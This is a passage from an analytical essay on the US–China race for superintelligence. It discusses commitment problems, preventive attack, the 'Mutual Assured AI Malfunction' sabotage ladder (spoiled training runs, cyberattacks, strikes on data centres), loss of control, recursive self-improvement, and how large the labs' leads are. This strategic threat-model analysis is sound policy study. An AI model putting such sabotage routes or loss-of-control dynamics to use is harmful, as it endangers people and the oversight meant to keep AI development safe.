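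The leader's promise to treat everyone well may not keep the peace, because of what Fearon called a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a bargain to a war and still fight, because one of them will soon be strong enough to break the bargain and cannot bind itself to keep it.

As a simplified example, suppose two states have to divide a future worth 100. If the laggard attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the fighting, so it expects 40. Both states would prefer an equal split, which gives each of them 50. But even if the leader promised one, once it had a singleton it could seize everything while losing perhaps 5, so it would have no reason to leave the laggard more than 5. The laggard therefore attacks, because it expects more from war than from waiting. The leader also ends up worse off than under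 an equal split, and would bind itself to keep the promise if it could.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant, because the usual international pressure would no longer work. As a possible exception, he suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. American leaders might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need a way to verify that the AI had this rule and that nobody could remove it.

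A dominant United States might also leave China alone because subduing it would divert attention and resources, or because a few surviving missiles could still destroy American cities. China could hope for mild treatment for these reasons, but it would have no means of enforcing it.

### How the case for racing becomes a case for attack

Katzke and Futerman argue against an American race from its supporters' own assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Against a nuclear power, that advantage would have to include a way to stop nuclear retaliation. A Chinese government that shared this assumption and put its survival first would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, just as an American government would see a Chinese one.

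All-out war would threaten China's existence too, but its leaders might judge that they could keep a limited attack on data centres and chip factories from escalating that far. They might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. They would have to act before the United States finished its system, since a decisive advantage would by definition let the United States defeat any later attack.

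Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of such a war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China wouldn't be racing to build it either, and the United States would have lost its reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. They consider this unlikely, because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
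- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race than attack. The race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

The last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on a healthy lead to make time for safety work. The bigger the lead, the more reason the laggard has to attack. If China can steal American research, it can keep up and the United States gains little by racing, but if it can't, force may look like its only option. Tight security might also mean gathering the project in a few guarded places, where a single attack could do more damage.

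Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race as evidence that the runners-up would fight. In the game, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the players were not risking a real nuclear war.

The argument works best against someone who wants to race purely in self-defence and thinks China is already fully alert. An American who expects China to become alert in five years could, without contradiction, race now in the hope of finishing first. A government that wants a singleton for its own sake doesn't need a Chinese threat to justify racing. But both would still have to worry that China might notice in time to stop them.

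### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to produce restraint. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance or risk losing control of a superintelligence. Since every power can do this to every other, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

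They describe sabotage as a ladder of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or blackmailed employees secretly spoil training runs, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems at data centres, or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads beyond AI to other targets.

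Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the early steps of escalation would be enough. For the threat to keep the peace, they argue, states would have to agree roughly on what would provoke each step, so that nobody mistook a warning for the start of a war. States would also have to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and see into one another's projects. They would have to leave those projects open to sabotage instead of burying them in bunkers, which would mean deliberately keeping their most valuable technology within their enemies' reach.

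*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would invite sabotage. The paper argues that rivals would easily notice a huge, heavily guarded complex in the desert and that its purpose would be obvious. It also argues that the plan assumes China would accept either lasting inferiority or the risk of a runaway AI without trying to stop the project.

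In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare preventive action against the leader to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In that case a state did use preventive force to protect a balance of power, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. It is therefore weak evidence of what China would dare to do to the United States, or the United States to China.

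### Why sabotage might fail

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and retaliation is almost sure to do terrible damage. But AI improves gradually, so a leader can advance without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. A rival that can see a data centre may still not know how dangerous the system inside it is. An attack may also achieve little, because the leader can rebuild the data centre or move the work elsewhere.

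The threat may not be believable either. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be far more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also note that states treat training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, and that deterrence would require them to reverse this view.

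Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics are judging their plan by the wrong standard. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, so the victim must know who attacked and still be able to hit back. Sabotage happens before the leader has finished, and the fear of it can restrain a leader even if they would never learn who was responsible. They are right about this, but prevention is more demanding in another respect, because the attack has to stop the leader from finishing rather than just inflict damage.

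Some evidence suggests that rivals could sabotage the leader. In 2025, the most advanced AI needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that gave off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies was lax, and powerful states could have blocked the supply of the best chips for months or years. A commenter defending the plan under Wildeford and Delaney's article added that stealing a finished model is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the leader's advantage over the thief.

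Several critics object that nobody knows where to draw the line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues draw it at the point where a large fleet of AIs begins doing AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, who reviewed the plan in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would need to draw the line earlier, when AI still looks like ordinary software and an attack is harder to justify.

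The red line for an attack need not be exact to deter a rival. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. But the threat protects something everyone recognises as vital. A state that attacked over a new research method would first have to persuade the world, and perhaps its own generals, that the method was a threat.

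Even a believable threat may fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked, so it might as well continue. This would be decisive if halting left the state with nothing, but if rivals attack only fully automated research, a state that refrains from such research keeps its commercial AI and everything else it has built. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

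Delaney later estimated the probability of each step. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not to succeed.

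### What would make an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when states might use force. It identifies four factors, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect superhuman AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the change to come fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

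A small example shows how these factors combine. Let p be the chance that the leader's project would give it control over the laggard, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, and e the chance that the attack would lead to all-out war. The laggard values its independence at 1, subordination at 0 and all-out war at −W. If an attack that stays limited costs it nothing, it gains by attacking when

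$$e<\frac{pq}{1-p+pq+W}.$$

| Chance of subordination (p) | Chance the attack works (q) | Cost of all-out war (W) | Attack pays if the risk of all-out war is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 14% |
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 8% |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 4% |

A state that gives the leader only a 10 per cent chance of dominance should attack only if it is almost certain that doing so won't start an all-out war. A state that is nearly convinced the leader will dominate should accept a much larger risk, unless it thinks nuclear war would be far worse than subordination. Public talk of a permanent American lead could therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't speed up the race, because it raises potential attackers' estimates of the chance of dominance.

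Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still treat a preventive attack on an AI programme as a future possibility. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could help turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody had planned to attack a data centre.

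### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

All of this matters much less if a country with nuclear weapons can defend itself against one with superintelligence. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it probably can, because even a vastly superior AI would struggle to make a nuclear power harmless. A country can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks. If its rival builds an excellent missile shield, it can smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. It can also decide its moves by tossing a coin in private, and no intelligence can predict the result without seeing the coin.

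His most general argument is that disarming a nuclear power would be an extremely complicated operation that has to work the first time. An AI could simulate it, but nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy, and the attacker could lose several cities if one assumption was wrong. Factories would also have to build any new weapons and armies would have to field them, however brilliant the design.

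Fearon concedes that he has no answer if one assumes superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow. An AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, for example, would defeat any defence. But he argues that anyone who believes this should want to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He arrives at much the same dilemma as Katzke and Futerman, but from the sceptical side.

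If Fearon is right, a laggard with a secure nuclear force can safely wait, and the leader can't become a singleton without that laggard's consent. But the laggard will wait only if it believes it is safe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that national leaders may attack because they fear a disarming strike that is technically impossible. Fearon expects that if AI made nuclear forces look less secure, states would build more weapons to restore their confidence, which would carry its own dangers.

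### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, so those years are a rough test of what happens when one country has a weapon that looks decisive and its rival does not. The American monopoly made the Soviet Union hurry. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. With help from spies, Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium design and tested it in August 1949, though the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date.

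Some people in the West wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union while it lasted. One was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues mention. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and a military review the next year found that atomic attacks on Soviet cities would not by themselves bring surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, raised the same objections and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that year.

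This history gives some reason to think that states shrink from preventive war even when the stakes are enormous. But the AI case differs in several ways. In the 1940s, the country that considered attacking was the leader, whereas the fear about AI is mainly that the laggard will attack. The Soviet Union could wait out four years of American monopoly because its army protected it and it expected to catch up. A country facing a singleton might expect no such protection and no chance to catch up. American planners also lacked good information about where to strike, while large data centres are easy to find. And a hacker can damage a data centre without starting the kind of war that Truman refused.

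### Whether the threat slows the leader down

If the two sides have no agreement about sabotage, it may just harm them both. In Root's one-round game modeling the United States and China, each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. The threat of sabotage restrains a leader only if stopping would spare it from attack.

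The threat of sabotage or attack is most likely to slow a bid that depends on a few visible data centres and still has years to go. The leader then has time to take a warning seriously, and its rival has time to escalate gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see mutual deterrence as having an advantage over racing because it slows both sides. They warn, however, that it could become very unstable if AI projects learned to resist hackers and other saboteurs, leaving a missile strike as the only threat.

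A threatened leader has strong reason to learn to withstand an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a leader that, instead of giving in, promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres, and keeps rivals guessing about what its AI can do. Burdette and Demelash also suggest dispersing and hardening data centres, and keeping spares, so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient without trying either to win the race or to slow it. These measures make a strike less tempting, but they also weaken the threat meant to discourage a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening as a sign of hostile intent.

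Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a rival that can't see how close the leader is to succeeding may assume the worst and attack early. Sarah Kreps, who also wrote for the RAND collection, thinks such uncertainty is more dangerous than the technology itself, and that a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, secretive one.

Near the end of the race, the threat of attack is more likely to speed the leader up. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice that AIs have taken over the leader's research and to organise an attack. If the leader needs a year from that point to reach superintelligence, it can expect an attack before it finishes, so it has good reason not to start. If it needs only two weeks, as Abecassis fears, it can finish before the attack comes, and each day of caution adds to the risk of discovery, so a careful developer would be in more danger than a reckless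 one.

The threat of attack probably slows an open bid for a singleton at first, but it also pushes the leader to hide and protect its work. As that work becomes harder to find and attack, the threat restrains the leader less and becomes another reason to finish quickly.

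## Whether a leader would use its lead to make the system safe

People who think the race will happen anyway argue that a careful developer with a wide lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still finish first.

Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, his essay series of June 2024. He expected that once AIs could do AI research, they might make a decade of progress in a year or less. Researchers would have very little time to work out how to control such fast-changing systems, and none to spare if a rival was close behind. He argued that a two-year lead would be much safer than a two-month one, because the leader could give up part of it to work on alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its developers intend.

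Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, set out his entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would hold the lead, even if only temporarily. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. The essay is mostly about the good AI could do, and Amodei writes less than Aschenbrenner about using a lead to proceed cautiously. In a later essay, which Semafor summarised in January 2026, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

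The physicist Max Tegmark replied to the coalition plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that a race to build AGI that nobody can control is a suicide race, not an arms race that someone can win, because whoever finishes first loses control along with everybody else. The plan would work only if researchers solved the control problem before the lead ran out, and he saw no sign that they were close. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and to build AI tools that people could control.

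Tegmark's reply does not rule out a lead long enough to solve the problem. For the plan to work, the leader must have such a lead, know that it does, and choose to use it to make the system safe, and its rivals must not catch up in the meantime.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Gan's takeoff model gives a rough idea of how much a leader could reduce the risk of catastrophe by using its lead to halt capability research. Gan assumes that a one-year halt at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continued, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is the AI Futures Project's guess at what a strict safety regime could achieve, which Gan applied to a one-year halt. By his formula, a three-month halt would leave a 66 per cent chance, six months 57 per cent, and two years 18 per cent.

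A lead is worth less if the developer gained it by hurrying. Suppose a project would take 18 months at its normal pace. If it hurries to save six months and then waits six months, it still takes 18 months in all, but more of that time comes late, when the AI is more powerful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case that time for safety research is more useful late in development, when researchers can study the systems that matter and use them to help with the research. But they point out that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of AI is in use for half as long, so researchers learn less from it. They add that some dangers, such as misuse or a preventive war, call for laws and international agreements, which governments can't speed up much.

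A developer that gets ahead because its rivals slow down does gain time. This is one argument for restricting chip sales to China.

### How large the leads are

The leading American companies are very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, according to that week's *Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly drawn level by 17 November, so Anthropic's clear public lead lasted little more than a week.

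China is not far behind either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

These figures cover only released models, so they may miss large differences between unreleased ones. They also leave out computing power, and American companies have far more of it. Still, a lead of three months is close to the two months that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no margin for safety. By Gan's formula, using all three months for safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 per cent.

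According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A small lead may be enough if researchers are a few months from a solution, but no country has a lead that would help if a solution is ten years away.

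The gaps could widen if AI speeds up the leader's own research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

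When progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Researchers' output may have increased even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that because progress also depends on computing power, doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a tenfold increase in what each researcher gets done. If the acceleration continued to compound, a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. A leader that got this help from AI first could pull away quickly. But OpenAI has a model about as good as Anthropic's, so both companies may be speeding up together. In that case, the dangerous stage would come sooner, and neither company would gain a lead it could use to make its system safe.

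### Whether the leader knows how far ahead it is

A leader that doesn't know it is ahead may hurry anyway, as the United States did in the missile race of the 1950s when it thought it was behind. AI companies can see each other's released models but have to guess about what their competitors haven't released.

Even a company's own position can be hard to judge. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had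 met its threshold for dramatically faster progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster. If every competing company withholds such evidence to protect its lead, none can tell how far ahead it is. Anthropic might then never act on its promise to delay when no rival is close, because it could be well ahead without knowing it.

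Outside evaluators could help by telling each company roughly how far ahead or behind it was, without revealing how its rivals had made their progress. But this would reassure only the leader. A company that learned it was losing might take more risks, the danger Armstrong and colleagues found in a race where everybody's strength is public.

### What the leader gives up by slowing down

How much a leader loses by spending its lead on safety depends on how decisive the contest is. In Gan's model, a lab is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. If it spends six months of that lead on safety, its chance of winning falls from 55 to 44 per cent. If the contest were ten times as decisive, the same six months would lower its chance only from nearly 100 to 98 per cent.

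A narrow lead, by contrast, discourages waiting. In the more decisive contest, a lab one month ahead has a 51 per cent chance of winning, which falls to 33 per cent if it loses that month. A race for a singleton is presumably very decisive, so a leader could wait without much risk if it was far ahead, but could hardly wait at all if it was not. This supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on a wide margin, but it also means that his plan gives little protection in a race as close as the present one.

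Gan also calculates what happens when one of three level labs slows down and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Share of compute the careful lab puts into capability research | Share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | If all three had to use the careful lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
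| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the careful lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three labs together. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. That is useful, but to achieve it the lab almost stops its capability research and so gives up most of its chance of winning.

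The rivals slow down because, with one competitor nearly out of the race, each is more likely to win, so each has less to gain from extra speed and more to lose in a catastrophe. But when one of N evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and if it is worth less, the rivals speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows down. Since the losers of a race for a singleton might keep almost nothing, a contender that slowed down for safety would probably lead its rivals to slow down at least a little.

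Gan's labs start level, so the table describes a careful developer without a big lead. A lab with a big lead might slow down, still finish first, and then stop the others, which would remove the danger from their systems as well. Roussel and colleagues found that even a developer that is ahead takes a risk by pausing, because a laggard that doesn't fear catastrophe enough may race in the meantime.

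### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the leading companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still thought that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. At the end of November, he outlined a law to limit the pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

His main worry is full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without people taking part or understanding the work. He proposes a law requiring a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed the next large training run by about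 six weeks.

Two groups have estimated how much time this would gain, both with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

- Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff.
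- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delayed training run gains even less. Lifland estimates two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. All of these figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the agreement between the two groups is only weak evidence that the figures are right.

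In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposed minimum would gain about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought it needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. Even if six more generations of Claude came before the dangerous stage, the waits would total only 84 days. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the 60 or 90 days.

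Amodei concedes to critics of racing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better from first place but also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz replies that a company can then improve the industry's practices without trying to lead it. If Mowshowitz is right, influence over others is a weak reason to race, and the case for leading rests mostly on the time a lead gives a company to make its system safe.

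Amodei also concedes that a careful leader is not enough, since he wants a law to hold everyone back. Anthropic accepted a delay of 14 days when OpenAI was level with it, which counts against the view that a company in a close race will never slow down. But Amodei, its chief executive, thinks the law should require at least 60 days, and the difference suggests how much of a lead a careful company will give up while its rivals remain free to continue.

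In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to adopt safety controls and have outsiders audit them. The accord doesn't limit speed, and according to Gan, it leaves each lab as much reason to hurry as before. He tested what would happen if such controls led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute. The labs gave up part of the added safety to go faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75 to 54 per cent, but a common rule on speed with the same safety research would cut it to 4 per cent.

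### Whether rivals would catch up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any developer could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15, but there may be no level at which a country could overpower one just a level behind. Like Fearon, they doubt that factories could turn an AI's designs into weapons quickly enough.

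Followers have several ways to stay close:

- They can steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state, the two philosophers put AI companies at level two or three.
- They can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation, which needs only ordinary access to the product.
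- They can benefit from diminishing returns. If each advance costs more than the last, pushing ahead is harder than catching up.

Aschenbrenner also worried about theft and urged American labs to tighten security before China could steal their most important secrets. Better security would protect a lead, but it would also make the lead look more threatening to outsiders.

The main reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that AIs doing their own research could turn a small lead into a huge one before a thief could use what it had stolen. They accept that this might happen, but argue that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have won.

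They summarise their case by revising the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. The added danger lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which is still better than the 0 for holding back alone. Doubts about the winner's advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to that of mutual restraint. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

In the revised game, racing is never the worse choice. A country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. These changes alone therefore don't show that racing is in nobody's interest. To conclude that countries should hold back, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need two further claims, and they argue for both. The first is that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and the second is that cooperation has its own benefits, such as shared safety research. If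 mutual restraint were worth even slightly more than racing while the rival holds back, the game would become a trust game.

Gan's model suggests that having no leader might be safer than having a careful one. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to guard secrets. But real companies would publish late and withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement could read whatever they published.

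### One project instead of several

A country could also widen its lead by merging its AI companies into a single project. With no rivals at home, the project would have less reason to cut corners, and it would have all of the companies' chips. In Gan's model, three labs that pooled their compute and kept the same research share would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18, about five and a half months ahead of a foreign project with one lab's compute. But this lead, too, comes from going faster, so using it for safety work would mostly add back the time the merger had saved.

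In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, were unsure whether merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing overall. It would end the race among Western companies, but might push China to race harder. A single project might be better protected from spies, but would also be a more tempting target. They were most concerned that it would give too much power to whoever ran it, and tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake.

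Under Gan's formula, a foreign rival can cancel almost all of the benefit of merging competing labs. A single lab with no competitors would accept a month's delay that removed just 0.25 per cent of the hazard, the same as under the common rule. If it faced one equally capable foreign project, it would need 5.0 per cent, still well below the 8.3 per cent for three competing labs. But a merger on this scale would look much more like a bid for world dominance than three companies selling software do. If each side came to believe that the loser would keep nothing, the figure would rise to 8.0 per cent, nearly as high as for three competing labs.

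## How much the aim of a singleton adds to commercial and military motives

Companies and governments would still compete over AI if they expected it to bring large profits and better weapons but knew that nobody could ever use it to gain lasting control over everyone else. The prospect of a singleton accounts for any difference between that race and the real one in how fast contenders go, how many precautions they drop, and how much they hide.

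The prospect of a singleton adds two motives, the hope of winning lasting control and the fear that a rival might win it. The objection to racing for a singleton covers both, because one party's bid frightens the rest. OpenAI's founders wrote mostly about the fear, so evidence that the prospect matters isn't evidence that many contenders want to rule.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

A company would hire the best researchers, buy all the chips it could, guard its methods and ask for light regulation whether it wanted profits or world domination. A company that wanted domination would also need sales to pay for its chips, and one that only wanted sales might tell investors that it was about to transform the world.

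When companies are already racing as fast as they can, it is also hard to tell which motives are driving them. Suppose a company would spend $150 billion a year on chips for the hope of profit alone, and $200 billion for the hope of control alone, but chip makers can supply only $100 billion's worth. The company would still spend $100 billion if it lost either one of these hopes, so an observer might conclude that neither mattered.

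When computing supply is limited, eager developers may pay higher prices instead. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This is a sign of urgency, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the same quarter, so customer demand could explain the urgency.

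Even a more precise measure of the labs' pace would not help much in telling a race for a market from one that would ruin the losers. In Gan's model, one can infer only the product of two things from the pace, which are how decisive the contest is and how much of the industry's value is in the prize. In his baseline, half of the value is in the prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The labs would go exactly as fast if all of the value were in the prize, leaving the losers with nothing, and a year's head start multiplied the odds by only 1.6.

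### What each motive should lead contenders to do

The motives are easier to tell apart by what contenders do with their AI than by how fast they build it.

| | Profit | Military advantage | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | Sell them as soon as they are ready | Buy or adapt them for particular military tasks | Keep them inside and use them to build stronger ones |
| Secrecy | Hide methods, advertise results | Hide capabilities from adversaries, share some with allies | Hide methods and results from everyone |
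| Chips | Sell them to anyone who pays | Keep the best ones from adversaries | Deny them to every serious rival for good, whatever it costs |
| When to stop | When the next advance would cost more than it earned | When the armed forces can deter or defeat any likely enemy | When nobody can catch up |

The last row would be the best test, because a contender that wanted control would keep going after further progress had stopped being profitable. Progress is still very profitable, so no leading company has yet had to choose whether to continue without that incentive.

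The prediction about military systems is weaker. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars of international relations have focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which works only in specific domains. Commanders might still want a general system for planning or intelligence work, so a defence ministry that buys one isn't necessarily seeking world dominance.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. Rijo reports that the company took in $17.0 billion in the three months to September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was an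 accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. The loss is therefore little evidence that the company was spending for reasons other than money.

The company has also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion a year. The plan is risky, because the company also has to pay wages and other costs, and its sales could fall. But investors can hope to make money from it even if nobody ever rules the world. They could hope for the same at the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that the press expected in October. That was 22 to 29 times this annual revenue, which is high but not absurd for a company growing this fast.

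Anthropic's way of selling its models also fits a commercial motive. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users, and it has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121 billion. A company that planned to shut out every rival would take a large risk by paying rivals so much and depending on them for sales. Anthropic may have had little choice, though, because few other suppliers have enough chips.

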